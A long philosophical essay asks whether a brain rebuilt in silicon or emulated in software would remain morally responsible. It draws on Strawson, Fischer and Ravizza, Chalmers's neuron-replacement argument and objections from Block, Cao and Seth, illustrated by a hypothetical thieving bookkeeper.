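# Moral responsibility and brain-like networks: would a brain rebuilt in silicon still be answerable for its acts?

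## What makes someone responsible, and what copying a brain would mean

A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Normal adults are responsible for most of their acts. If a rock falls from a cliff and kills a walker, the rock is not responsible, but a person who threw it would be. What adults do depends on their brains, and a brain is a network of many billions of nerve cells, none of which understands right and wrong. Suppose engineers built a working copy of such a network out of silicon chips. Would the copy be responsible for its acts, as the original was? If so, some feature of the network presumably explains why, and other things that share this feature, perhaps companies, language models or neurons growing in a dish, may be responsible for their acts too.

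An amateur philosopher asked nearly this question in the opening post of *Morality and Networks*, a thread on an online philosophy forum. The poster assumes that souls play no part and treats moral agency, which means being able to act rightly or wrongly and having to answer for it, as a product of the nervous system. In this account, stimuli excite receptors, signals spread through the network, and every signal strengthens or weakens some connections. Over time, these changes amount to concepts and understanding. The argument then proceeds in four steps.

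1. A brain rebuilt in silicon would keep all the moral agency of the original.
2. So carbon is not what matters.
3. So some property of the network must be what matters. (The poster's guess is a property of "network topology", a term that the post never defines.)
4. So any network with that property should count as a moral agent, whether or not it is a brain.

The cases that test step 1 are a brain that surgeons replace with silicon one neuron at a time, a copy that behaves the same but feels nothing, an emulation that its operators can rerun and predict, and a murderer copied into software. The gradual replacement and the unfeeling copy also test step 2, because anyone who thinks living tissue matters has to say what it contributes in those cases. The tests for step 3 are a fruit fly's wiring diagram running on a computer, human brains whose condition excuses their owners (a sleepwalker's,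 or a patient's after brain damage), and one emulation running on two differently wired machines. Neurons in a dish, language models, companies and nations test step 4.

Step 2 follows from step 1, provided that "what matters" means "what is necessary". The poster then arrives at the network by elimination, but showing that carbon is dispensable rules out only carbon. Responsibility might still depend on a body, an upbringing, feelings or a place among other people.

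### "Brain-like networks alone"

The claim that brain-like networks *alone* are responsible may mean that only brain-like networks are responsible (necessity) or that being brain-like is enough by itself to make a network responsible (sufficiency). Neither claim follows from the other, since a company that was responsible without being brain-like would refute only the necessity claim, and a brain-like network that bore no responsibility would refute only the sufficiency claim.

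Step 4 claims that having the property is sufficient for moral agency. This is attractive because every uncontroversial moral agent so far has had a brain. But that fact would at most suggest that a brain is necessary, and only weakly, since every such agent has also had a liver. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, warns of the opposite mistake. Because adult humans are the one agreed example of moral agents, people easily take something that is *enough* for agency in humans, such as self-consciousness, and treat it as a requirement for everything else.

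Having a brain-like network is not enough to make something morally responsible. An infant has a human brain, but nobody sensible blames an infant for breaking a vase. Anyone who argues that brain-likeness is enough must therefore mean likeness to a normal adult's brain in the relevant respect, and they still have to say which respect that is.

An infant is a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it, but it is not a moral agent, because it cannot itself do wrong. The forum poster writes of "moral agency, and moral worth" together, as if a network that had the first would automatically have the second. According to Semler, the common view in the literature is that all moral agents are also moral patients, but the thesis leaves the question open because nothing obvious rules out an agent whom nobody can wrong.

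Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an artificial being that differed from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration. Like the forum argument, theirs infers equal standing from the absence of a relevant difference, but its conclusion concerns what others owe to the being. It would take a separate argument to show whether a copied brain owes anything to others, and whether blame is appropriate when it falls short.

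### Control, knowledge and ill will

Accounts of responsibility usually start from two conditions: the person had control over the act, and they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. People ordinarily excuse themselves by denying one or the other. Someone who says "I was pushed" is denying control, and someone who says "I had no idea your hand was there" is denying knowledge.

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), approached responsibility from the blamer's point of view. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help or acted out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the slip does not. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses *reactive attitudes*. They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another, and they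 rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of regard. Resentment on someone else's behalf is indignation, and moral blame proper begins there. Guilt is a reactive attitude toward oneself.

Strawson sorts excuses into two groups. Excuses in the first group, such as "He didn't know" or "He couldn't help it", are meant to make others drop their resentment over a particular injury while still regarding the person as responsible in general. Those in the second, such as "He's only a child" or a plea of severe mental illness, are meant to exempt the person himself, at least partly, from resentment. Others then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat, train or simply avoid him. This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but people who see someone wholly in this light can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Children become responsible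 gradually, and a parent's scolding starts as something like a rehearsal of blame and turns into actual blame as they grow up.

Being made of silicon appears in neither group, though nobody was offering it as an excuse in 1962. Strawson thinks people are beyond resentment when they are incapable of ordinary relations with others, which may be because they are deluded, because their behaviour makes no sense in terms of conscious purposes, or because they lack any moral sense. A faithful copy of a normal adult's brain would have none of these problems unless the adult already did. So his account seems to favour step 1. But he also traces the reactive attitudes to human nature and to membership of human communities, and he denies that the whole framework of attitudes needs, or could have, a justification from outside. A reader could conclude that if people turned out to be incapable of resenting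 a machine, they would not be missing any further fact about its responsibility.

One well-developed account of how much control responsibility requires is *guidance control*. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza give a first approximation: a person guides an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is weakly responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, as opposed to a seizure. Their finished account requires moderate responsiveness instead, which has two parts.

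Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. It has to be regular, meaning that the reasons the process would pick out must form a pattern an outsider can follow, and some of them must be moral reasons. Weak responsiveness is not enough, because it would include a thief who would leave a coat on its peg if and only if the shopkeeper were wearing a green hat. He responds to something, but nobody could make sense of it. Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons recognised, and its standard is deliberately low. In at least one possible situation, the same process, faced with a sufficient reason to do otherwise, must lead the person to do otherwise for that reason. A man who keeps a wallet he knows he ought to hand in has no excuse if he would have handed it in had the owner been watching, because his deliberation can move him to act.

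The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Roughly, this means that he has come to see himself as the source of what the mechanism produces and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame him for it. Without this condition, a man would be responsible for a sensible train of deliberation that a neurosurgeon had installed in him overnight.

If a copied brain would do what the original would have done across the whole range of situations, and for corresponding inner causes, then it recognises the same reasons and reacts to them as often, so it is as responsive as the original. Ownership is less clear. People take responsibility for their own deliberation as they grow up. The copy would wake with memories of growing up and the resulting dispositions, but it would not have gone through that history in silicon. The definition alone does not settle whether the copy makes the mechanism its own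 the first time it acts and accepts the blame, or whether it is in the same position as the neurosurgeon's patient.

Critics have also found a gap in how the account applies to humans. A person can have a moderately responsive mechanism and still act against a particular reason that he was unable to recognise, in which case blaming him seems misplaced. Fischer and Ravizza's definition still describes a kind of control that a person can have even if earlier causes fixed everything he did. This will matter for an emulation that others can predict.

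### Copying a brain

A brain emulation is a model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour and mental functions when it runs. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the method as copying the function of a biological nervous system into software. The forum poster has something slightly different in mind. A brain rebuilt in silicon sounds like hardware, with a small device in place of each neuron, whereas an emulation is a program, and the computer that runs it may have circuits that look nothing like a brain. The difference often doesn't matter, but it does for step 3, because "the network" could mean either the simulated wiring or the machine's own wiring.

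A process's *substrate* is the material in which it takes place. Substrate independence is the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Addition is an example, since an abacus and a pocket calculator can both do it. Step 2 extends the claim to moral agency. The usual support for this is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, whatever fills that role. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes wincing, a wish for it to stop, and more care next time.

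Multiple realisability is the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically very different things. It is associated with functionalism, and Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s. Humans feel pain and so, very plausibly, do octopuses, whose nervous systems are laid out quite differently, so pain cannot simply be a particular state of a human brain. Semler considers the general idea hard to deny, because people already attribute mental states to other animals and human brains can reorganise themselves, and applies it to moral agency too. The octopus is evidence that different arrangements of nervous tissue can produce pain, but it does not show that a silicon chip could, since a state that can occur in several physical systems need not be possible in all of them. The best-known attempt to settle whether a chip could is the thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons.

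*Ethical biological naturalism and the case against moral status for AIs* (2023), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, attacks the philosopher John Danaher's view that a thing deserves moral status if it consistently behaves like other things that have it. The essay argues that moral status depends overwhelmingly on consciousness, and that an entity that does not duplicate the brain's causal mechanisms for consciousness has a weak claim to being conscious, however it behaves. This is a serious objection to granting moral status to a program that merely talks like a person, but its force against a copied brain is less clear. A device that replaced each neuron might well duplicate those mechanisms without using neurons, depending on how finely one describes a mechanism. The essay is also about moral status, which primarily concerns moral patients, those who can be wronged. Its argument applies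 to moral agents only if responsibility requires feeling, which Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) denies.

### Topology, in five dots

Step 3 depends on the word "topology", which people use loosely. A small network can be drawn as five dots, labelled A to E, with arrows from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E. The dots are units, and the network's topology is the pattern of arrows connecting them. Adding, removing or redirecting an arrow changes the topology, but moving the dots around the page doesn't. Signals in this network can only travel outwards from A, so it is *feedforward*. Adding an arrow from D back to A would let signals travel in a loop, making the network *recurrent*, as brains are.

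Suppose an insult activates A, activity in D triggers a punch, and activity in E makes the body turn and walk away. If the connection from A to B has a strength of 0.9, the one from A to C has a strength of 0.1, and the other two are equally strong, an insult mostly leads to a punch. If the 0.9 and 0.1 are swapped, it mostly leads to walking away. Two networks with the same wiring can therefore respond to an insult in opposite ways because their connection strengths differ.

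A network can be drawn as dots joined by arrows, with a number on each arrow for the strength of the connection. If the dots active at this instant are coloured in, the colouring will change from moment to moment while the arrows and numbers stay the same. The same drawing could also be made in ink, in chalk, or from beads and string. Wiring, connection strengths, momentary activity and material are therefore separate, and a copy could preserve some of them without the others. A connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (junctions) between them, mainly records wiring.

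By this standard the forum poster picked the wrong word. *Morality and Networks* attributes understanding to signals that strengthen or weaken connections, and those are changes in the numbers. The line between wiring and numbers is not perfectly sharp, since a connection of strength zero is no connection, and real brains also grow and lose synapses as they learn. Wiring and strengths together still leave out activity, which differs between a person asleep and the same person at breakfast an hour later, even though the wiring and strengths are nearly the same. A more careful step 3 would refer to organisation, meaning the wiring, the strengths and the activity they support, and would leave out only the material.

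### Capacities, relationships or a decision

On relational accounts, which Semler associates with Alice Crary and David Gunkel among others, whether a being belongs to the moral community depends on its relationships with existing members rather than on its own make-up. In some versions, people first treat a being as socially significant and only then project the important properties onto it. One respondent in the forum thread came close to this view, suggesting that people hold one another responsible because they can imagine being one another, and that they cannot do this with a computer. On a relational account, the same copied brain might be a moral agent in one family but not in another, depending on whether the family welcomed it home or switched it off. Others treat membership as a decision. Joanna Bryson, writing about moral patients, argues that the place of machines in a moral system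 is for people to choose rather than discover.

Semler would rather judge candidates by their capacities than by their relationships. If an extraterrestrial, TJ, arrived speaking good English and nobody understood its insides, there would be no history of relationships to consult. First impressions would rest on things like a human-looking face, which on a commercial machine somebody may have designed to please. As people have begun to keep pigs as pets, they have come to think more highly of pigs' moral status. A relationist may say that the friendship raised that status, but presumably the friendship was possible because of the pigs' intelligence and ability to learn, which they had all along. People can also revise their view downward, as when someone warms to a voice on the telephone and then finds out that it was an automated message. Semler adds that those inside the moral community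 have long shut others out on the pretext that they could not form the right relationships. A decision about whom to admit that is not arbitrary will follow a consistent rule, and a rule that admits humans because of their capacities will admit anything else that has the same ones.

The argument relies heavily on the example of the pigs, which is about moral patients. Blame may be more relational than protection is. A person can wrong an animal that nobody has ever met, but blame seems to need someone who makes a demand and someone who can grasp it. Still, being able to grasp and answer a demand is itself a capacity, so a follower of Strawson could accept a good part of what Semler says.

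Semler acknowledges in the thesis that this approach covers only capacities that someone could in principle test for, so it would miss any component of moral agency that no observation can reach. Semler replies that any other method would miss it too. The four capacities Semler treats as central are action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume would put more emphasis on emotion, and those in the tradition of Kant on reason. This disagreement matters less for a copied brain than for most candidates, because a faithful copy would carry over the workings of both. It matters a great deal for a company, which some philosophers count as an agent in its own right.

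## A brain replaced by silicon one neuron at a time

Step 1 of the forum argument was that a brain rebuilt in silicon would keep all the moral agency of the original. The usual support for such claims is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a living person's neurons with chips, one at a time, while the person goes on talking. Chalmers (1995) worked it out in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, still lists gradual replacement among the reasons for thinking that computers could have experiences. Chalmers's subject is phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Philosophers call its felt qualities, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, *qualia*. He does not discuss responsibility, but one can adapt the argument to it.

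### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, according to which two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs, regardless of what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably enough.

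Chalmers begins by supposing that the principle is false. There could then be a silicon machine, Robot, that had exactly his organisation but felt nothing, and a series of small changes would lead from him to Robot. In the first change, a chip replaces one neuron. Converters turn the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. When a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips no longer need converters between them. As the patches of silicon grow, they use chemical signals only at their edges, where they meet the remaining cells. Chips also replace glia, the other main cells of the brain, if they turn out to matter. Throughout, the brain controls a body in the normal way, and every system in the series says and does what Chalmers would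 have.

If Robot feels nothing, experience must either disappear suddenly at one particular chip or fade gradually as neurons are replaced. If it disappeared suddenly, surgeons could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that chip and its neuron back and forth. Chalmers cannot disprove this, but it would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any found elsewhere, and the location of the break would be arbitrary.

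Suppose instead that experience fades. Halfway along the series is Joe, who has a headache and is watching a basketball game in a noisy crowd. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and may complain about the noise. But because his experience has faded, he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge of pain. So Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible. People's experience fades as they fall asleep, but so does their functioning, and they don't go on believing that they are wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. Chalmers concludes that experience doesn't fade, and that Robot was conscious.

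This leaves open the possibility that a silicon brain sees blue where the original saw red. To exclude it, Chalmers divides the series into ten stretches. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable jumps to connect them, so in some stretch the experience must change noticeably while only a tenth of the brain changes. Chalmers then imagines surgeons installing the silicon circuit for that tenth in his head as a backup, with a switch that passes control between the neurons and the chips. Each time they flip the switch, his experience of the apple on his desk changes between red and blue. He notices nothing, even while looking straight at it, because his organisation is the same either way, and so is everything he is disposed to think and say. He calls these "dancing qualia" and thinks them even harder to accept than Joe. He presents both arguments as showing what one must accept to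 deny his principle, and does not claim to have proved it.

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in his own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss it. The later blog post *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) explains that because the chips perfectly mimic whatever signals introspection normally works from, the person would report no change whether or not there had been one. The philosopher Ned Block makes the related objection that anyone who infers unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour has assumed the point at issue, and Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, more or less endorses this. These objections seem right. If someone distrusts Robot's word about its own feelings, they have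 no obvious reason to trust Joe's. But the loss the objectors describe would not affect what the person says or does, which makes the replacement a better argument about responsibility than about experience.

### The same argument about responsibility

Ruth, a bookkeeper, moves money from a client's account into her own. She knows that this is theft, and she would have left the money alone if she had thought the client was about to check the books. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, she is responsible because, through her deliberation, she can recognise moral reasons and react to reasons. Now suppose that surgeons had replaced one of her neurons the week before with a chip that gives the same output as the neuron would for any input. She would still have known that it was theft, and the prospect of an inspection would still have stopped her. The same would be true if they had replaced two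 neurons, a million, or all of them.

The argument has four premises:

1. Ruth was responsible for her acts before the surgery.
2. Each chip does whatever its neuron would have done in any circumstances.
3. If every part does what it would have done, Ruth as a whole recognises the same reasons and acts on them in the same circumstances.
4. Nothing else that her responsibility depends on goes missing.

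Few people would dispute premise 1, and premise 3 is fairly safe, so premises 2 and 4 are the most open to challenge. Someone who accepts that the chips work but denies that Ruth is still responsible has to name something else she has lost.

The switch makes it harder to argue that responsibility depends on the neurons. Suppose that part of Ruth's brain runs on neurons in even minutes and on chips in odd ones, and that she makes the transfer at 10.07. If responsibility depended on the neurons, she would be excused because she acted in an odd minute. Ordinary excuses, such as "I was pushed" or "I didn't know", point to something unusual in how the act came about, whereas Ruth's deliberation took the course it would have taken a minute earlier. Responsibility can diminish, as it does when someone develops dementia, but then the person also loses some capacity.

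Replacing Ruth's neurons one at a time preserves the steps of her deliberation as well as her behaviour. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes Blockhead, a well-known imaginary machine in which a computer full of spreadsheets replaces the whole brain. At each moment the computer looks up the state of the body's senses and finds the movement listed next to it, so the body behaves just as it would have with its own brain. Pelczar defends a view on which the wiring between a brain's inputs and outputs is irrelevant to whether it has a mind. For Fischer and Ravizza, however, it matters which process actually produced the act, and it is hard to see how looking up a row in a spreadsheet could amount to recognising that theft is wrong.

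The gradual surgery also helps Ruth meet their condition that the process must be the agent's own. A copy that wakes up with memories of someone else's childhood might fail it. Ruth goes on deliberating, apologising and taking the blame throughout, so she has about as much chance to make the altered process her own as anyone whose brain changes with age.

### Many harmless steps

Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but if someone keeps taking grains, eventually no heap remains. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and it casts suspicion on any argument that proceeds by small steps. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument in the form most open to this objection. It says that replacing one neuron makes a negligible change, so consciousness stays the same, and surgeons can repeat this until the whole brain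 is silicon. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) calls arguments of this sort "always fallacious" because they deny the reality of change. He is criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a man who replaced his body part by part would remain the same person. Hauskeller also points out that water at 20 °C stays liquid when it cools by one degree, and then by another, but starts to freeze at a definite point, an example that doesn't depend on a vague word like "heap".

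Chalmers responds to the charge that his argument is a sorites by saying that he allows for a continuum, and claims that the cases in the middle, such as Joe, are implausible for independent reasons. The freezing water is a better objection because it involves a real threshold. But ice behaves differently from water, whereas Chalmers stipulates that the person's functioning stays the same at every step.

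Whether Ruth stays responsible depends largely on how closely each chip reproduces the behavior of the neuron it replaces. If every swap leaves her responses to reasons exactly as they were, they will be the same after billions of swaps. But if each swap changes them slightly, the changes could add up until she no longer responds to reasons as she did.

### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Godfrey-Smith thinks there are no perfect functional duplicates, only systems that are more or less similar in what they do. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two synchronized processes might fall slightly out of sync. These differences would accumulate as more neurons were replaced, so he sees no reason to believe that experience would be unaffected. Chalmers has answered that neurons are noisy, so their responses to a given input vary within a certain range, and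 a chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron itself reliably can. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own normal activity, and that comparing single responses misses how these changes compound over time.

This is a good reason to doubt that Ruth's experience would stay exactly the same, but a weaker reason to doubt her responsibility. Whether she sees the transfer as theft probably doesn't depend on a millisecond's difference in timing, and her original neurons were always changing too, which didn't excuse her. People also wouldn't have to trust a chain of billions of steps, because they could question Ruth after the surgery to find out which reasons she recognises, and watch whether she acts on them. Nobody has a comparable test of whether red still looks red to her.

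The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do far more than fire or stay silent. Nitric oxide spreads through brain tissue and affects neurons without passing through synapses. Glial cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal. An input can also change a neuron internally, which alters its later responses, so a chip would have to copy those changes too. It would also have to be fast, and Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. There may be little besides a neuron that could do everything a neuron does, as quickly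 and in as small a space.

A functionalist can accept all of this. Cao's reasons are functionalist, and she notes that her argument is compatible with organisational invariance. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the right organisation. A key made of butter won't open a lock because butter is too soft, but any material that is hard enough would work. If Cao is right, carbon matters because of what it can do, and perhaps no other material can do it. Step 1 of the forum argument would then concern a brain that nobody could build.

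Responsibility might not require such a complete copy. Cao doubts that anyone could reproduce a whole mind in another material, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Moral deliberation, however, is not a very specific capacity. In *Everything and More*, a sceptical article about brain emulation, Eric Mandelbaum emphasises that chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how neurons function and can activate or silence entire circuits. Chips that handled only the electrical signals might leave Ruth able to explain why theft is wrong but too apathetic, or too angry, to be influenced by those reasons. The chips would have to reproduce the effects of the chemicals, whether or not they contained the chemicals themselves.

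### What living tissue might add

Some philosophers would still object even if the chips performed every function of the neurons they replaced. According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else can perform those functions, while Block thinks biology contributes something besides function.

Much of this opposition goes back to John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle thinks that simulating understanding on a computer doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In his view, brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and a machine doesn't acquire those powers by running a program, since a suitable arrangement of water pipes could run the same program. Functionalists reply that a simulated addition *is* an addition, and that the dispute is over whether thinking is more like adding or more like raining.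 The storm is also a poor comparison for Ruth's chips, which send real signals to real muscles.

Chalmers quotes a later book, from 1992, in which Searle imagines the replacement from the patient's point of view. As the silicon spreads, the patient finds that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but he hears his voice, which he no longer controls, telling the doctors that he sees a red object. If this is what would happen, it matters for responsibility, because Ruth would have had no control over her body when it stole. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new thoughts. The remaining neurons work as they always did, and Searle is surely not suggesting that the chips produce the thoughts. Unless the mind is separate from the body, a new belief such as "I'm going blind" must show up in some process, and the processes are the same as before. This reply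 is convincing, and it applies to Ruth's decisions as much as to her eyesight.

According to Pelczar, Block holds in *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) that an artificial brain could run the same algorithms along the same pathways as a human brain and still not be conscious, because it would not use biological processes. Block's main candidate for what is missing is the way nervous systems keep converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He points out that the only systems people are sure are sentient work like this.

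*Everything and More* describes another argument by Block, against functional theories of consciousness in general. In experiments from 1960, people briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue afterwards picked out one row, they could report three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters but had access to only a few, and therefore that experience cannot simply be availability for thought and speech.

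Other researchers dispute this reading. Even if it is correct, people's brains must have stored the letters, since a cue could retrieve any row, and Ruth's chips would store them in a corresponding way. So the experiment mainly challenges theories that equate experience with availability, rather than Chalmers's principle, which concerns a much finer level of organisation. Godfrey-Smith, who shares Block's general outlook, also doubts the electrochemical proposal. A purely electrical nervous system might be very fast but would have trouble rewiring itself through experience. Chemical synapses therefore make sense as a design, but he doesn't yet see why they should explain feeling.

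Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is large-scale electrical activity, including the rhythms that doctors record as brain waves. In one experiment he describes, fruit flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to larger objects, but they became more likely to attend to the small one when researchers associated it with reward by activating a reward circuit in the fly's brain. A faster rhythm that the fly's brain produces by itself then synchronized with the small object's flicker. He conjectures that felt experience depends on combining such rhythms with signals between cells. Block has asked him why the flicker of electric lights doesn't obviously disturb people's experience, which he concedes is a good question.

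A functionalist can reply that if these rhythms help direct attention, they are part of the brain's organisation, and a chip that failed to reproduce their effects would not be an adequate replacement. Godfrey-Smith does not object to artificial hardware as such. He thinks a conscious machine might not have to be alive, but would need physical activity of roughly this kind.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness more closely to life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that carrying out the right computation is not enough for consciousness. A computer's software can be separated from its hardware, but he thinks a brain can't be divided this way. Neurons are living cells that must sustain themselves through metabolism, which is also a theme of Godfrey-Smith's earlier work. One of the brain's basic tasks is to keep the body alive. Seth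 considers conscious machines unlikely on the present path, but more likely if machines become more like brains or living things.

The functionalist will ask what a neuron's metabolism adds once a silicon part reproduces all the neuron's effects on the rest of the brain. Ruth keeps her living body, so her silicon brain would still regulate her heartbeat, temperature and hunger. She would lose only the metabolism of her brain cells. Perhaps feeling depends on that metabolism, but it is hard to see why recognising a theft would.

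Schwitzgebel rejects Chalmers's argument but also doubts that neurons are special. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* he imagines at least a thousand alien species that plan, talk and cooperate as humans do. He argues that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only humans were conscious, as it would be if humans lived at the exact centre of the universe. His argument gives only limited support for thinking that Ruth is conscious, because the aliens became sophisticated independently, while engineers designed her chips to imitate neurons.

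### Chips in the skull or a program on a computer

Ruth's chips are connected to one another much as her neurons were. An emulation would instead store each neuron's state as numbers in an ordinary computer's memory, and a processor would update them in turn.

Some opponents accept that a brain made of silicon chips could be conscious, at least in principle, but deny that running a program is enough. In an Oxford blog essay on biological naturalism, Iglesias points out that an artificial heart contains no living tissue but still pumps blood. Iglesias allows that an inorganic brain could similarly be conscious, but not a digital computer that merely runs a program. Godfrey-Smith likewise says that an artificial system must have the relevant properties, not just model them. Integrated information theory also separates the two cases, because it ties experience to a machine's physical causal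 structure.

Chalmers treats a brain run by people the same way as one rebuilt in silicon. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its work. These people gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of every component's state, until one person does everything. If the records still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, he thinks the experience remains, though it does not belong to the person doing the work. One could doubt that the pattern survives, since the records now change only when that person updates them.

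The difference between chips and a program seems to matter less for responsibility. The simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but if a program simulating Ruth's brain controls her hands and moves the client's money, the money is really gone. The program would also have held back whenever Ruth would have. Speed could matter, because a program that took a year to simulate one second could not pull a child out of the road, and nobody could fairly blame it for failing to. It might still control other acts, such as writing a letter. Searle would object that the program doesn't understand what it is doing, which is a much stronger claim than that it feels nothing. The case against its responsibility would need this stronger claim, unless responsibility requires feeling.

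### If the opponents are right about experience

Suppose the chips do everything the neurons did, but Ruth gradually stops feeling anything. She still says the transfer was theft, still tries to hide it, and would still have held back if the client had been about to check. The argument therefore shows that she keeps the control Fischer and Ravizza describe, and at least the practical side of knowing what she was doing.

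An opponent might answer that without feeling, Ruth may also have no desires. *Everything and More* suggests this could be true of a brain emulation, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Such an emulation might then have no beliefs either, since on many theories a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to produce action. If Ruth had no beliefs or desires, nothing she did would count as stealing.

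This is the best candidate for what goes missing, but it is hard to reconcile with what Ruth does. Mandelbaum worries that emulations without motivation would do nothing on their own, but Ruth gets up, goes to work and hides what she has done. Something in her is doing what her wish for the money used to do. The opponent has to say that this isn't a desire because she doesn't feel it, and that without felt desires she is not to blame.

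Even if that reply fails, the replacement does not support step 3 of the forum argument, which says that some property of the network is what matters. The surgeons preserve Ruth's wiring, connection strengths, activity and memories, and she also keeps her body and her place among other people, so we cannot tell from her case which of these her responsibility depends on.

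## A copy that behaves the same but feels nothing

Suppose that after the surgery Ruth feels nothing but still keeps her promises and apologises when she has hurt someone. Philosophers call such a being a *zombie*, meaning one that functions and behaves just like a conscious person but has no phenomenal consciousness. A zombie can still use what it sees and remembers when it reasons, plans and talks. Ned Block calls this availability of information *access consciousness*, and Ruth has as much of it as before. When she moves the client's money, she knows, at least in this sense, that she is stealing.

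Asking whether she is responsible can mean asking whether she had a duty to leave the money alone, is to blame for taking it, or deserves to suffer for it. Definitions of moral agency tend to mention duties, accountability, praise and blame together, but Semler points out that an agent might have some of these without the others. The case that responsibility requires feeling is weakest for duty and strongest for deserving to suffer.

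### Duties without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity the philosophers ask for except consciousness. Semler thinks they could succeed, because a robot without felt experience could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and possess moral understanding.

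An agent acts, rather than merely moving, when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Beliefs don't seem to need feeling. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Intending something is largely a matter of having a plan. Desire is harder, because some theories define wanting something partly as taking pleasure in getting it or in the prospect of getting it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire. This reply works for pleasure that comes after the desire is satisfied, but less clearly for pleasure in the prospect. Semler's case is stronger on the more popular theory, which defines a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. People can want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard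 without any feeling of wanting. On this theory, Ruth wanted the client's money even if she felt no wish for it.

Having a moral concept means being able to apply it properly, including in new combinations, and probably also to tell moral rules from mere conventions. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make, but would not grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler answers that the blind woman would still have the concept of red, and could learn that blue calms people and even why it does. Pain is the concept most likely to cause trouble for a zombie, but people think about others' pain without feeling it. Ruth knows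 that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and letting it change one's decisions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are not moral agents, because beings that don't feel cannot value anything, and without valuing anything they cannot act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. In Véliz's view, a moral agent has to feel the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people also make moral decisions without feeling any pull, and sometimes have to decide against the pull they feel. If someone turned out to have made a whole series of flexible moral decisions without any influence from feelings, nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive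 to reasons.

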